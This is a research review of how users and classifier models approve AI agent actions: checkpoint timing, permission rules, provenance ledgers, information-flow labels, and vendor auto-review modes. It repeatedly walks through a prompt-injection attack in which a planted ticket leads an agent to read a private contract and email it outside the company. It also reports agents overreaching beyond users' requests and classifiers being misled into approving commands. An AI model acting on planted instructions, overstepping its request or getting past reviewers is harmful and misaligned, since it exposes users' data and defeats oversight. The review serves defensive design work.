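Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the timing of checks as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people supervise agents. When the final result was wrong, most participants went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. Frequent checks take time, but an error that goes unnoticed for many steps means more steps to search and more work to repeat.

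Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c*(*j*) + *P*(*i*, *j*) · *V*(*j*) + Σ *E*(*m*) · [*D*(*m*) + *f*(*m*) + *R*(*m*) + *V*(*m* − 1)]

where the sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, and

- *c*(*j*) is the time the user needs to confirm the result after step *j*.
- *P*(*i*, *j*) is the chance that every step since the last check was right. If the agent gets step *k* right with probability *p*(*k*), this is *p*(*i* + 1) × … × *p*(*j*).
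- *E*(*m*) is the chance that the first error is at step *m*, which is *p*(*i* + 1) × … × *p*(*m* − 1) × (1 − *p*(*m*)).
- *D*(*m*), *f*(*m*) and *R*(*m*) are the times to search the steps up to *m*, to explain the correction, and for the agent to redo steps *m* to *j*.
- *V*(*x*) is the expected time remaining after step *x* with the best choice of later checks. It is zero once the user has verified the last step.

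A program works backwards from the last step, where there is always a check, and finds the best next checkpoint from each position. In one example, the agent's chances of getting steps 1 to 5 right are 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% respectively, and all the times in the calculation are equal. Once the user has verified step 1, the best schedule has checks after steps 2, 3 and 5. There is no check after step 4 because the agent is fairly reliable by then and the final check is close.

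Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 participants, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 participants preferred them. Each confirmation also took 38% less time, since there were fewer steps to consider.

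The benefit depended on when the agent made its mistake. Checkpoints reduced the time by about 29% for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% for late ones. The experiment compared checkpoints with a single check at the end, so it doesn't show whether well-timed checkpoints catch as many errors as a prompt before every action.

The model has a serious gap as a defence against attacks, because the only loss it counts is time. It treats a wrong email as a step to redo, although the user can't get the email back. In the three-server attack, the email is the last step, and the formula places the check for that step only after the email is sent. The success probabilities come from the agent's usual accuracy, which is a poor guide to what it will do after reading a hostile ticket. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that errors can have irreversible consequences, and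 suggest studying mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions.

A mandatory prompt is worthwhile only if users refuse enough of the harmful actions. Suppose one email in 1,000 is harmful and the prompt takes 7.9 seconds, the average time per action for Yan's participants who approved everything. If users refuse 13.6% of harmful emails, the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands, the prompt saves time overall only if a harmful email would lose the user more than 7.9 ÷ (0.001 × 0.136) seconds, or about 16 hours. At a refusal rate of 60%, that threshold is under four hours. More prompts would tend to lower the refusal rate and raise the threshold.

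### Rules by consequence

Yan's experiment tested rules based on what an action does, regardless of which tool performs it. Users chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. A person who doesn't recognise a tool's name can still decide whether an agent may spend money.

The 113 participants were US residents recruited online, and Yan excluded people who worked in the software industry. All supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, in which an assistant sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. Eleven actions were necessary for these tasks, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven were overreach, actions beyond what the user had asked for. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 lounge pass, delete an old timesheet and read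 private messages.

The first group approved every action. In the second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the user. The third group set one standing rule per category before the day began, and five harmless actions outside the categories ran automatically.

| | Approval of every action | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
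| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

After adjustment, the group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model review (3.2 to 25.8), but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The model had referred all seven overreach actions to the user, so this second comparison is between people and doesn't show whether a model judges better. The time saved by standing rules was too uncertain to count as a real difference.

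Participants mostly chose not to decide in advance. They set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". The "ask" rules led to prompts for 199 overreach actions, and participants approved 133 of them. Another 15 overreach actions ran under "allow" rules, for a total of 148.

Selection could explain the higher approval rate. People who chose "never" for a category got no prompts about it, so those prompts went to more permissive participants. But selection can't explain why more overreach ran in total, because the 39.6% blocked includes everything that "never" rules stopped.

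Late recruitment isn't a good explanation for the gap either. Yan added participants to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended. In the original randomized sample, the gap between standing rules and approving every action was 25.0 points, slightly larger than in the full sample, although only 16 people in the original sample had standing rules.

The definition of overreach matters more. Yan counted any action outside the assigned tasks, even if the participant was happy with it. One such action was calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of those asked to approve every action allowed. Excluding that call, the groups approved 32%, 40% and 61% of overreach prompts, in the order of the table, so the gap persists. Still, some people may have wanted the $12 travel insurance, especially as the money was imaginary.

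Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, so they took a prompt as a sign that the system was working and examined it less. This would fit Li and colleagues' finding that security warnings can increase trust in a compromised agent. Yan did not test this explanation, and participants in all three groups reported similarly high feelings of control.

The categories were also broad. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride as well as the lounge pass, so "ask" was a sensible choice. Breadth doesn't explain the rules for private information, where both actions were overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing legitimate. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" there, though they couldn't know in advance which actions would come up. If everyone had chosen it, 36 of the 148 overreach actions would not have run, and the share blocked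 would have risen to 54%, about the same as with model review.

So "never" is the rule that protects a distracted user. In the three-server attack, a "never" rule for private information would block the document read regardless of the ticket's contents or how tired the user was. An "ask" rule would lead to the same uninformative prompt as before. But the "never" rule would also block every legitimate read of private information. In Yan's experiment, "never" rules stopped 11 necessary actions as well as 31 overreaching ones.

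Consequence rules also require software to identify what each tool does. Yan built an MCP proxy, a program between the agent and the server, that uses a language model to sort tools into categories by their names, descriptions and input schemas. In a simulation with human-labelled tools, "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%. The proxy doesn't check the arguments of individual calls, so it would give every query through Supabase's `execute_sql` the same label, whether or not the query was harmless. Yan also did not test tools with deliberately misleading descriptions.

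These errors did not affect the experiment, because Yan fixed its categories by hand. The experiment's main limits are that sessions lasted about 11 minutes, nothing real was at stake, and the assistant overreached with no attacker involved. Over a longer period, users might learn from a bad approval and change "ask" to "never". The three designs also differed in several ways at once, so we can't tell which feature made people approve more.

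Yan suggests showing people how many prompts "ask" is likely to produce before they choose it. Another suggestion is for the client to offer a narrower rule after repeated approvals, such as allowing messages to one person but still asking about new recipients. Users wouldn't have to foresee every case, but the rule would depend on their having been careful with earlier approvals.

### Predicting answers from past choices

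A client could also learn from a user's answers and stop asking when it can predict the next one. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people online to train an imaginary assistant. Each answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share particular data with a tool, such as passport details with a travel service. In five questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need.

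The researchers then built a predictor that combines two methods. In the first, a language model reads a few of the user's past decisions as examples. The second, collaborative filtering, uses the answers of people with similar preferences. The combined predictor was right 85.1% of the time. With no history for a user, its accuracy was 66.9%, and decisions from one to four earlier tasks improved this by 10.8%.

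Some errors are worse than others. Wu and colleagues report a precision of 92.8% and a recall of 85.2%. If both refer to decisions to share data, and cover the same decisions as the accuracy figure, then 1,000 decisions would include about 149 errors. In about 103 of them, the predictor would withhold data that the user was willing to share, which is inconvenient. In the other 46, it would share data that the user wanted to keep private, which is roughly 15% of everything the user wanted to withhold.

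The predictor can leave doubtful cases to the user. When it had to be more confident before deciding, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it is unclear from the wording whether it then decided 74.1% of cases or left 74.1% undecided. Out of 100 requests, the user would have to answer about 26 prompts in the first case and about 74 in the second.

Participants were also most consistent when the stakes were lowest. About 85% allowed everything or refused everything in the entertainment and smart home categories, but only 32% to 44% did so in shopping, finance and travel. Predictions about money and identity documents can therefore be much less accurate than the overall figure.

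Even a perfect predictor of people's decisions would reproduce their mistakes. Participants shared unneeded data in 78.2% of cases when the assistant asked for it and they believed the task required it. An attacker could exploit this by writing a ticket that says support staff need the contract to process a bug report. The predictor also covers only access to data, so it would have to learn separately whether the user wants an email sent or a file deleted.

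Some designs go further and turn a single answer into a broader rule. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a system for comparing permission designs and used it to test six of them in three scenarios. According to Yan, one of the six creates such rules, and the tests showed that they may not fit later cases. For example, approving one email to a colleague could become permission to email anyone at the company, including someone who shouldn't see a contract.

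Brigham and colleagues found that user input can significantly strengthen privacy and security, that AI help can reduce the effort of deciding, and that no design was best in every situation. They used three simulated responders instead of people, which lets researchers repeat tests cheaply and include permission fatigue. But the results depend on how well the simulation matches real users, whose behaviour in Yan's experiment would have been hard to predict.

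### Effort, formal rules and enforcement

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions, published between 2024 and early June 2026, and looked for three qualities:

- Twelve proposals keep the user's effort low, for example by accepting rules in plain language or predicting them from the task.
- Eleven express rules in a formal system with exact meanings.
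- Twelve enforce rules deterministically. Either ordinary code checks each call, or the user decides, so enforcement doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

No proposal fully combines all three. Of the twelve that keep effort low, five also enforce rules deterministically and two others use formal rules. The combination is hard because the easiest way to spare users effort is to have a language model interpret what they want, and a model can misread a request or follow planted instructions. Exact rules avoid these errors during enforcement, but someone has to write them.

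Michael and Roesner think a system with formal rules, deterministic enforcement and infrequent prompts is achievable, and they consider AC4A and Prudentia the two closest to it. AC4A has no concrete formal system, and its enforcement code comes from third-party tools and may itself use AI. Prudentia has formal rules and deterministic enforcement, but it prompts users to override its default rules on every query. Even a system with all three qualities would enforce only the rules it was given, so separate grants could still combine into an attack.

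Two of the proposals change their rules in response to the user's answers and don't let the user prevent or reverse the change. One careless click could then affect many later actions, and the user might never see another prompt about them.

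## Does it help to show people where the action came from?

Showing people how an agent arrived at an action probably helps them refuse harmful requests, although the most direct evidence is one small experiment. Volunteers in that experiment approved 55.0% of harmful requests when they saw a plain prompt, but 24.2% when the dialog also explained what the action would do, given the agent's earlier steps. They took twice as long with the fuller dialog, so it suits agents that rarely prompt. Labels that mark which data is untrusted can reduce the number of prompts, but sometimes the agent completes fewer tasks as a result.

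### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

Hossain and colleagues ran the experiment to test their Cumulative Consent Ledger, an approval dialog designed for cumulative violations, which look permitted until someone considers the earlier steps. The software behind it works as follows:

1. A recorder outside the agent logs every tool call, with its arguments, the files and other resources involved, and the effects it observes.
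2. A tracker adds each event to a graph of what the agent derived from what, in which each new item inherits the sources of all its inputs.
3. Before a consequential call, a monitor works out what the call would do given this history, and compares the result with the user's policy.
4. The monitor returns "unknown" if the record is incomplete, "violation" if the effect would break the policy, and "allowed" otherwise.

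The dialog shows the user's original instruction word for word, the file's history, and the exact tool, file and recipient, but not the verdict. A short statement just above the buttons connects these details. In the accounting example, the user reads that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that the agent is about to send it to the approved auditor. The user has to compare this with the instruction to send "summary totals only", and can also open the recorded events behind the statement.

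An approval covers only the arguments the user reviewed. If the arguments change, the software checks the call again. This makes the action that runs less likely to differ from the one shown in the dialog.

For the user who has connected ticket, document and email servers, the fourth prompt could read:

> You asked: "Summarize the new tickets."
>
> This message contains text from contract.pdf, a private document. Sending it would give that text to an address outside your company.

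The user can now see the mismatch without going back through the conversation, even though the statement doesn't mention the planted instructions.

The monitor might still return "allowed" for this email. The request doesn't mention documents or outside addresses, and the monitor allows anything the policy doesn't forbid. It could flag the email only if the user or their employer had written a restriction, such as "never send private documents outside the company". The experiment's scenarios included a policy, but someone who wants a quick summary of tickets may not have written one.

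### The user study

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each person made decisions about 12 requests from an agent, half of which were harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
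|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt with a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Prompt with the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, policy and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The log and the ledger contained the same facts, so the difference between their results shows the effect of organizing those facts. Participants approved 66 of 120 harmful requests with the plain prompt, 39 with the log and 29 with the ledger. Showing the facts in a log therefore prevented 27 approvals, and organizing them in a ledger prevented 10 more.

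It is uncertain whether the ledger works better than the log. After adjustment, people approved harmful requests 7.9 percentage points less often with the ledger, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often. The adjusted rate of harmless approvals was 1.7 points higher with the log, also with a wide interval. The ledger was about five seconds faster, and the interval for that difference barely excludes zero. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance and call it exploratory.

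Both interfaces with full histories took more mental effort than the plain prompt. On a standard mental workload questionnaire, participants rated the log at 44.3, the ledger at 43.0 and the plain prompt at 27.3. The ledger seems to save people some of the effort of piecing the history together, but they still have to read it.

The ledger didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either interface. For example, an agent might copy private rows into a spreadsheet, turn the spreadsheet into a chart and put the chart in a presentation. One sentence about the presentation may not make that chain clear. The attack on the three servers has a shorter chain, since the text goes straight from the document into the email.

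Half of the requests in the study were harmful, a far higher share than in ordinary use. This probably made people more suspicious, and may be one reason they refused 45% of harmful requests even with a plain prompt. Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command among routine prompts, refused it only 13.6% of the time.

Suppose instead that one request in 1,000 is harmful and that people decide as they did in the study. Over 1,000 requests, users would spend 4.7 more hours with the ledger than with plain prompts and refuse 0.31 more harmful actions, or about 15 hours of extra reading for each additional harmful action refused. They would also refuse about 142 harmless requests, up from 83 with plain prompts. In practice, people who saw so few harmful requests would probably start skimming the statement, as they do other prompts.

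### When the record is incomplete

Hossain and colleagues assumed in the user study that every statement was correct, so they tested the monitor separately. They ran it on 120 points in scripted tasks where an agent was about to break the policy, and on 120 harmless ones. It detected 107 of the violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised five false alerts on the harmless cases. It detected 95.0% of the local violations, which are visible in the call itself, and 86.2% of the cumulative ones.

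They also used the monitor as a gate that blocked every "violation" and "unknown" without asking anyone. Two agents carried out harmful actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attacks without the gate, and in 6 and 7 with it. With the gate, each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. The agents used small language models with about 8 billion parameters, and more capable ones might behave differently.

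The table shows how the monitor did when the researchers removed parts of it or made its job harder. The last column is for one of the two agents with the gate on.

| Monitor | Cumulative violations detected | Harmful actions carried out, of 120 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86.2% | 6 |
| Facing a fixed adaptive attack | 75.0% | 12 |
| With partial records | 63.8% | 8 |
| Without the derivation graph | 60.0% | 18 |
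| Without the user's policy | 37.5% | 27 |
| Without a memory of earlier steps | 20.0% | 31 |

With partial records, the monitor detected far fewer violations, but the agent carried out only two more harmful actions because the gate also blocked the unknowns. Blocking them also reduced legitimate work, and the agent completed 76.7% of harmless runs, down from 83.3% with complete records. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknowns to the user with a note of what is missing. This could let some of that work go ahead, but it would also bring back prompts that lack the information people need.

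Records of where an action came from are likely to be incomplete when servers belong to different vendors. The client can log each call and its result, but not what happens inside a server. A file server might return a report without any record that someone exported it from the payroll system. If a tool shares a whole folder when the agent asks it to share one file, the result may show only that the call succeeded. When the agent moves a file from one vendor's service to another, the copy gets a new identifier, and neither server has a record linking it to the original.

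To close these gaps, vendors would have to report sources and effects in a common format. The client would then have to decide which reports to trust, as it already does with tool annotations. A dishonest server could leave a private source out of its report, and the user would not see that source in the ledger.

### Faster checks and false confidence

A clear summary can also make people more confident in a wrong decision. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new display for Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent, in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. The original display listed the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. The new one added a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the step that supported it.

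Twelve employees of a large technology company used both displays to judge whether the agent's answers were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants who spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the original. But participants judged only 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display, compared with 35 with the original. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the original. With so few participants, all of these differences are uncertain.

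The checklist relied on the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display put a green tick beside it. The ledger is meant to avoid this by relying on recorded calls. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. But the ledger's statements in that study were all correct, so we don't know how people would respond to a wrong one. Hossain and colleagues call for a test with deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries.

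People can also check a lot and still miss the evidence that matters. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied considerably. A button that opens the event log may therefore do little for users who don't know which event to look for. This supports the ledger's practice of highlighting the events behind its statement, provided it picks the right ones.

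### Labels that decide when to prompt

Since a fuller dialog takes longer to read, a client should show it only when there is a specific reason for concern. Information-flow control, a security technique from the 1970s, offers a way to decide. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, adapted it to AI agents in a system called FIDES, which gives each piece of data two labels:

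- **Integrity** is either trusted or untrusted. Text that an attacker could have written is untrusted.
- **Confidentiality** is the set of people who may read the data.

Anything the agent makes from several inputs is labeled untrusted if any input is untrusted, and only people who may read every input may read it. For example, if Ana, Ben and Chen may read one document and Ben, Chen and Dee may read another, only Ben and Chen may read an email based on both.

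FIDES also labels the conversation. Once the model has read a stranger's ticket, FIDES treats the conversation as untrusted and every later call as something the ticket may have influenced. This covers planted instructions, which the ledger's graph can't connect to a call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, makes the general point that data can cause harm through its influence as well as its content. However, the labels don't show whether a particular ticket caused the call.

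In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used these labels to decide when an agent needs human approval. A consequential action, such as deleting a file, runs without a prompt only if the conversation and the arguments that matter are trusted. A call that sends data out can also run if every recipient is allowed to read the data. The user has to approve any call that fails these checks, while harmless reads always run.

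On their own, these rules would still prompt the user for nearly every consequential action after the agent had read one ticket. Like CaMeL, FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions. That model receives only a placeholder, such as `ticket_1_text`, which it can pass to a second model that has no tools. The second model reads the text, and its answer goes into another placeholder.

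In the three-server example, the main model would fetch the tickets and have the second model summarize them. The planted instructions could spoil the summary, but they couldn't make the main model open the contract or send an email. The user would get the summary without answering any approval prompts.

If the user had asked the agent to fix the reported bugs, the main model might need to read the tickets itself, which would make the conversation untrusted. The agent could still open the contract, since that is only a read, but the email would trigger a prompt because the attacker isn't among the people allowed to read the contract. Every legitimate bug fix that changes something would also trigger a prompt.

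Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, can reduce these prompts by asking the user to endorse a text instead of approving each resulting action. In their example, if the user confirms that an email listing ten tasks is trustworthy, the agent can carry out all ten without asking again. The user judges the source while looking at it, which is probably easier than judging its effects one by one. But if the user endorses a long ticket without noticing instructions planted in it, the agent will treat those instructions as trusted and take consequential actions based on them without a prompt.

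### Prompts saved and tasks lost

Kolluri and colleagues compared four ways of running an agent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging app Slack. The first requires approval for every consequential call. The second adds labels, the third is FIDES, and the fourth is Prudentia, which builds on FIDES and also tells the model about the rules so it can take them into account when planning. Each cell shows the total number of prompts across completed tasks, followed by the share of tasks completed.

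| Model | Approve every consequential call | Labels only | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4; 72.2% | 39.4; 72.2% | 7.8; 56.3% | 23.8; 61.4% |
| o3-mini | 48.2; 62.5% | 32.4; 62.5% | 18.8; 64.3% | 16.4; 69.8% |
| o4-mini | 48.6; 70.1% | 34.6; 70.1% | 36.8; 75.7% | 19.2; 73.2% |
| GPT-5 | 52.0; 72.3% | 40.4; 72.3% | 41.3; 78.9% | 7.3; 80.0% |

With GPT-5, the most recent model tested, Prudentia cut prompts by 86% and completed more tasks. With GPT-4o, FIDES cut prompts by a similar share but completed far fewer tasks, and Prudentia recovered only some of the lost tasks. The number of tasks lost therefore depends heavily on how well the model handles placeholders. Under Prudentia, GPT-5 completed 72.7% of the tasks without any prompts, so Michael and Roesner's criticism that Prudentia makes users override its rules on every query can apply only to queries that break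 a rule.

The agent completes fewer tasks if nobody is available to approve calls that fail the checks. In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, an unprotected agent completed 98.8% of banking tasks and 93.3% of Slack tasks, while an agent using FIDES with strict enforcement completed 52.5% and 47.6%. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules are meant to restrict. On this benchmark, 152 attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent and none against the agent using FIDES, after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark had misclassified.

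Prudentia also costs more to run. With GPT-4o, Kolluri and colleagues put the average cost of a banking task at 3.9 US cents, compared with 0.4 cents for labels alone. They hadn't tried to reduce the cost, and 3.9 cents is small next to the value of a user's time.

No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues counted prompts in runs without attacks, and assumed that a person would approve legitimate calls and stop harmful ones. The results therefore show how often an agent would have to ask for approval, but they don't measure whether people would make the right decisions.

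### Who supplies the labels?

Labels protect users only if they are accurate. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. That is reasonable for a controlled comparison, but outside a benchmark nobody has a list of the fields that attackers will use. A cautious client would have to mark more data as untrusted, which would lead to more prompts or more failed tasks. In the three-server example, a client can easily mark all tickets as untrusted, but a private document is harder to label when it contains a paragraph pasted from a customer's email.

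*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system for browser agents in which website operators label individual parts of each page, so that a shop can mark its prices as trusted and its customer reviews as untrusted. In tests with five models from 2026 on simulated websites, the agents completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of harmless tasks, and no attack succeeded. They needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, which gives some idea of how many prompts to expect when untrusted text is everywhere. Prudentia with GPT-5 needed about 0.09, if its benchmark contained the 97 tasks that Costa and colleagues count in AgentDojo.

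SOPGuard, a competing system in the same tests, prompts the user mainly when data moves from one website to another. It needed only 0.22 approvals per task, but more than half of the attacks on it succeeded. A low number of prompts therefore doesn't show that a system is good unless we also know which attacks succeeded. Zverev and colleagues, too, assumed an ideal user who always tells safe requests from unsafe ones, and their method requires website operators to add and maintain the labels.

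Strict inheritance marks too much data, as it does with lineage. *Sightline* (2026) calls this "label creep" and reduces it by estimating which inputs affected a result and keeping only their labels. On AgentDojo, this removed more unnecessary labels than six of the seven alternatives and let no attack through. The estimate can be wrong, so the client gives up some certainty in exchange for fewer prompts. *APPA* (2026) instead keeps the strict labels and helps the agent find a permitted way to continue after the software blocks a call. It can run at the gateway between an agent and its MCP servers, so developers don't have to retrain the model.

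Some harmful actions get through even when the labels are accurate. A ticket could contain an instruction to message a colleague a link to a fake login page. The message contains nothing private, so it passes the check on recipients and goes out without a prompt. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) simulates a stricter rule, in which untrusted data triggers human review even when an action is otherwise permitted. The share of successful attacks fell from 23.1% to 8.7%, with 0.57 prompts per harmless task. The reviewer was simulated, so this result also depends on an assumption about how carefully people read.

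Labels don't catch an agent's own mistakes either. If the agent in the accounting example misunderstood the user and attached the raw invoices, the conversation would still be trusted and the email would go out. The ledger could flag that email because it compares the file's history with the user's restriction.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that developers could use FIDES in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents, though Microsoft describes it as experimental. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* suggests also using the labels in approval prompts to highlight where untrusted data came from or who would gain access to private data. Much of the research on FIDES and its successors comes from Microsoft researchers, so independent tests would be valuable.

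A client could combine the two methods by using labels to decide when to prompt and a ledger to decide what to show. Suppose it cut prompts in the same proportion as Prudentia did with GPT-5 and still prompted for every harmful request. If one of 1,000 requests were harmful, the user would see about 140 prompts. At the ledger's 33.2 seconds each, these would take 1.3 hours, compared with 4.5 hours for 1,000 plain prompts, and the user would have more information for each decision. But 139 of the 140 prompts would still be harmless. We can't tell from Hossain and colleagues' study how carefully people would read the harmful one, because its participants expected trouble in every second request.

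## Should a model do the approving instead?

Even when an agent asks less often or shows more detail, a person still has to catch one harmful request among many harmless ones. In 2026, several vendors gave most of that work to a second model. Their own tests suggest that a model reviewer blocks more dangerous actions than users who click through prompts. However, in an independent test with ambiguous requests, one such reviewer missed most of the actions it should have stopped. None of these tests focused on attacks that pass through several servers.

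### From preview to default

Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for Claude Code users on Team plans and opened it to everyone on 10 July, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. As of 23 September, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still listed Manual as the starting mode on Enterprise plans and for developers using an API key. That had changed by November. Interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic planned the same default for most Claude apps from late October and promised to email Enterprise administrators before switching their organizations.

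*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar feature that OpenAI released for Codex in April. Auto-review was still optional in November. Cursor still asked before each MCP call in April, but in late May it added a mode also called Auto-review. By 23 June, Cursor's documentation called this mode the default, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026). VS Code's own agent still prompted by default in November.

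### How auto mode reviews a call

Anthropic's engineering post from March describes three steps:

1. Claude Code runs certain built-in tools without review, such as file reads and text search. It does the same for calls that match the user's own allow rules.
2. It allows file edits inside the project folder, because developers can inspect and undo those through version control.
3. A classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to MCP servers.

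In its first pass, the classifier outputs yes or no as a single token and is instructed to lean towards blocking. If it flags the call, it runs again on the same input and reasons step by step before deciding. The second pass clears most false alarms but also lets through some dangerous calls that the first pass had caught.

The default rules cover more than 20 kinds of action, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, switching off logging, or sending data to a service the user never named. As of September, Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* divided the rules into two groups. A user's request can't override the hard rules, which cover sending data outside the user's trusted environment. It can override the soft rules if it describes the exact action. Asking Claude to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, which overwrites shared history, but "force-push this branch" does.

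The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something. It also removes tool outputs, because they can contain planted instructions. A separate program scans those outputs before the agent reads them. If one looks like an attack, the program adds a warning before passing it to the agent.

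When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three calls in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. The table compares this with the other two products. The Codex column is based on OpenAI's *Auto-review*, as of May 2026, and the Cursor column is based on Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*.

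| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the model reviews | Shell, web and MCP calls, and file operations outside the project, unless a rule already covers them | Actions that would leave the sandbox, and MCP calls that need approval | Shell, MCP and web calls that are not on the allowlist and can't run in a sandbox |
| What it reads besides the call | The user's messages and earlier tool calls | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and outputs | The current request and the user's custom instructions |
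| When the agent has to stop | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews | When the classifier asks for the user's approval |

### What skips the reviewer

Switching to auto mode doesn't cancel most of a user's earlier grants. Claude Code suspends only the rules that would let arbitrary code run, and narrower rules still apply before the classifier. By Anthropic's description, an email tool with an "always allow" rule could therefore send a private document without any review. Cursor's allowlist works the same way for MCP calls. Old grants can still let data pass from one server to another, and the user sees even fewer prompts that might remind them of those grants.

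In Codex, the model reviews an MCP call only if the call needs approval, which depends on the server's own annotations for the tool or on the approval setting. In the three-server example, a file server that accurately labels its tool read-only could therefore supply the private document without a review, and the first review would come at the email.

Auto mode still prompts the user when a call matches one of their ask rules. As of September, the developer of an MCP server could also mark a tool as requiring user interaction, and no mode of Claude Code would then approve its calls automatically. An instruction in the conversation, such as "don't push until I review", is less reliable. The classifier enforces it, but Claude Code may drop the message when it condenses a long conversation.

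### Can a model judge where an action came from?

In the three-server example, Claude Code's classifier would receive the user's request for a summary, then the calls that read the tickets, opened a private document and addressed an email to a stranger. It would not receive the ticket's text, so it couldn't detect that planted instructions had led to the email. It may not need that information to block the email, because the user didn't ask for one and the rules forbid sending private data out. Anthropic makes this argument about an agent that reads a file telling it to post passwords to a web address. Posting them goes against the user's request regardless of what prompted it.

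The classifier has an advantage over a person at a plain prompt because it receives the original request and the whole series of calls together. In the accounting example, its input would include the instruction to send only summary totals. It would also include the shell command if the agent had used one to copy the raw rows. But if a server had built `report.csv` internally, the classifier would have little more than a file name to judge by.

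The classifier is at a disadvantage when the user wants the agent to act on what it reads. Suppose the user asks the agent to reply to each new ticket. The customers' addresses appear only in the tickets, so the classifier can't tell a customer's address from one that an attacker planted or one that the agent made up. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation and gives the example of a user who says "cancel my job", after which the agent cancels job abc123. The classifier can't check where that ID came from.

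The Codex reviewer can receive the ticket and compare the addresses, but then the attacker's text reaches the reviewer too. Trębacz and colleagues report that human testers and automated attackers found cases where Auto-review could be misled into approving commands. When Anthropic gave its classifier the agent's messages and the tool outputs, the classifier did worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. That test did not measure how well the classifier could trace an action to its source, so it's unclear which design does this better.

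### Error rates from the vendors

Anthropic's March figures come from three sets of data:

| Test | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked, from 10,000 real calls by Anthropic employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data thefts missed, from 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

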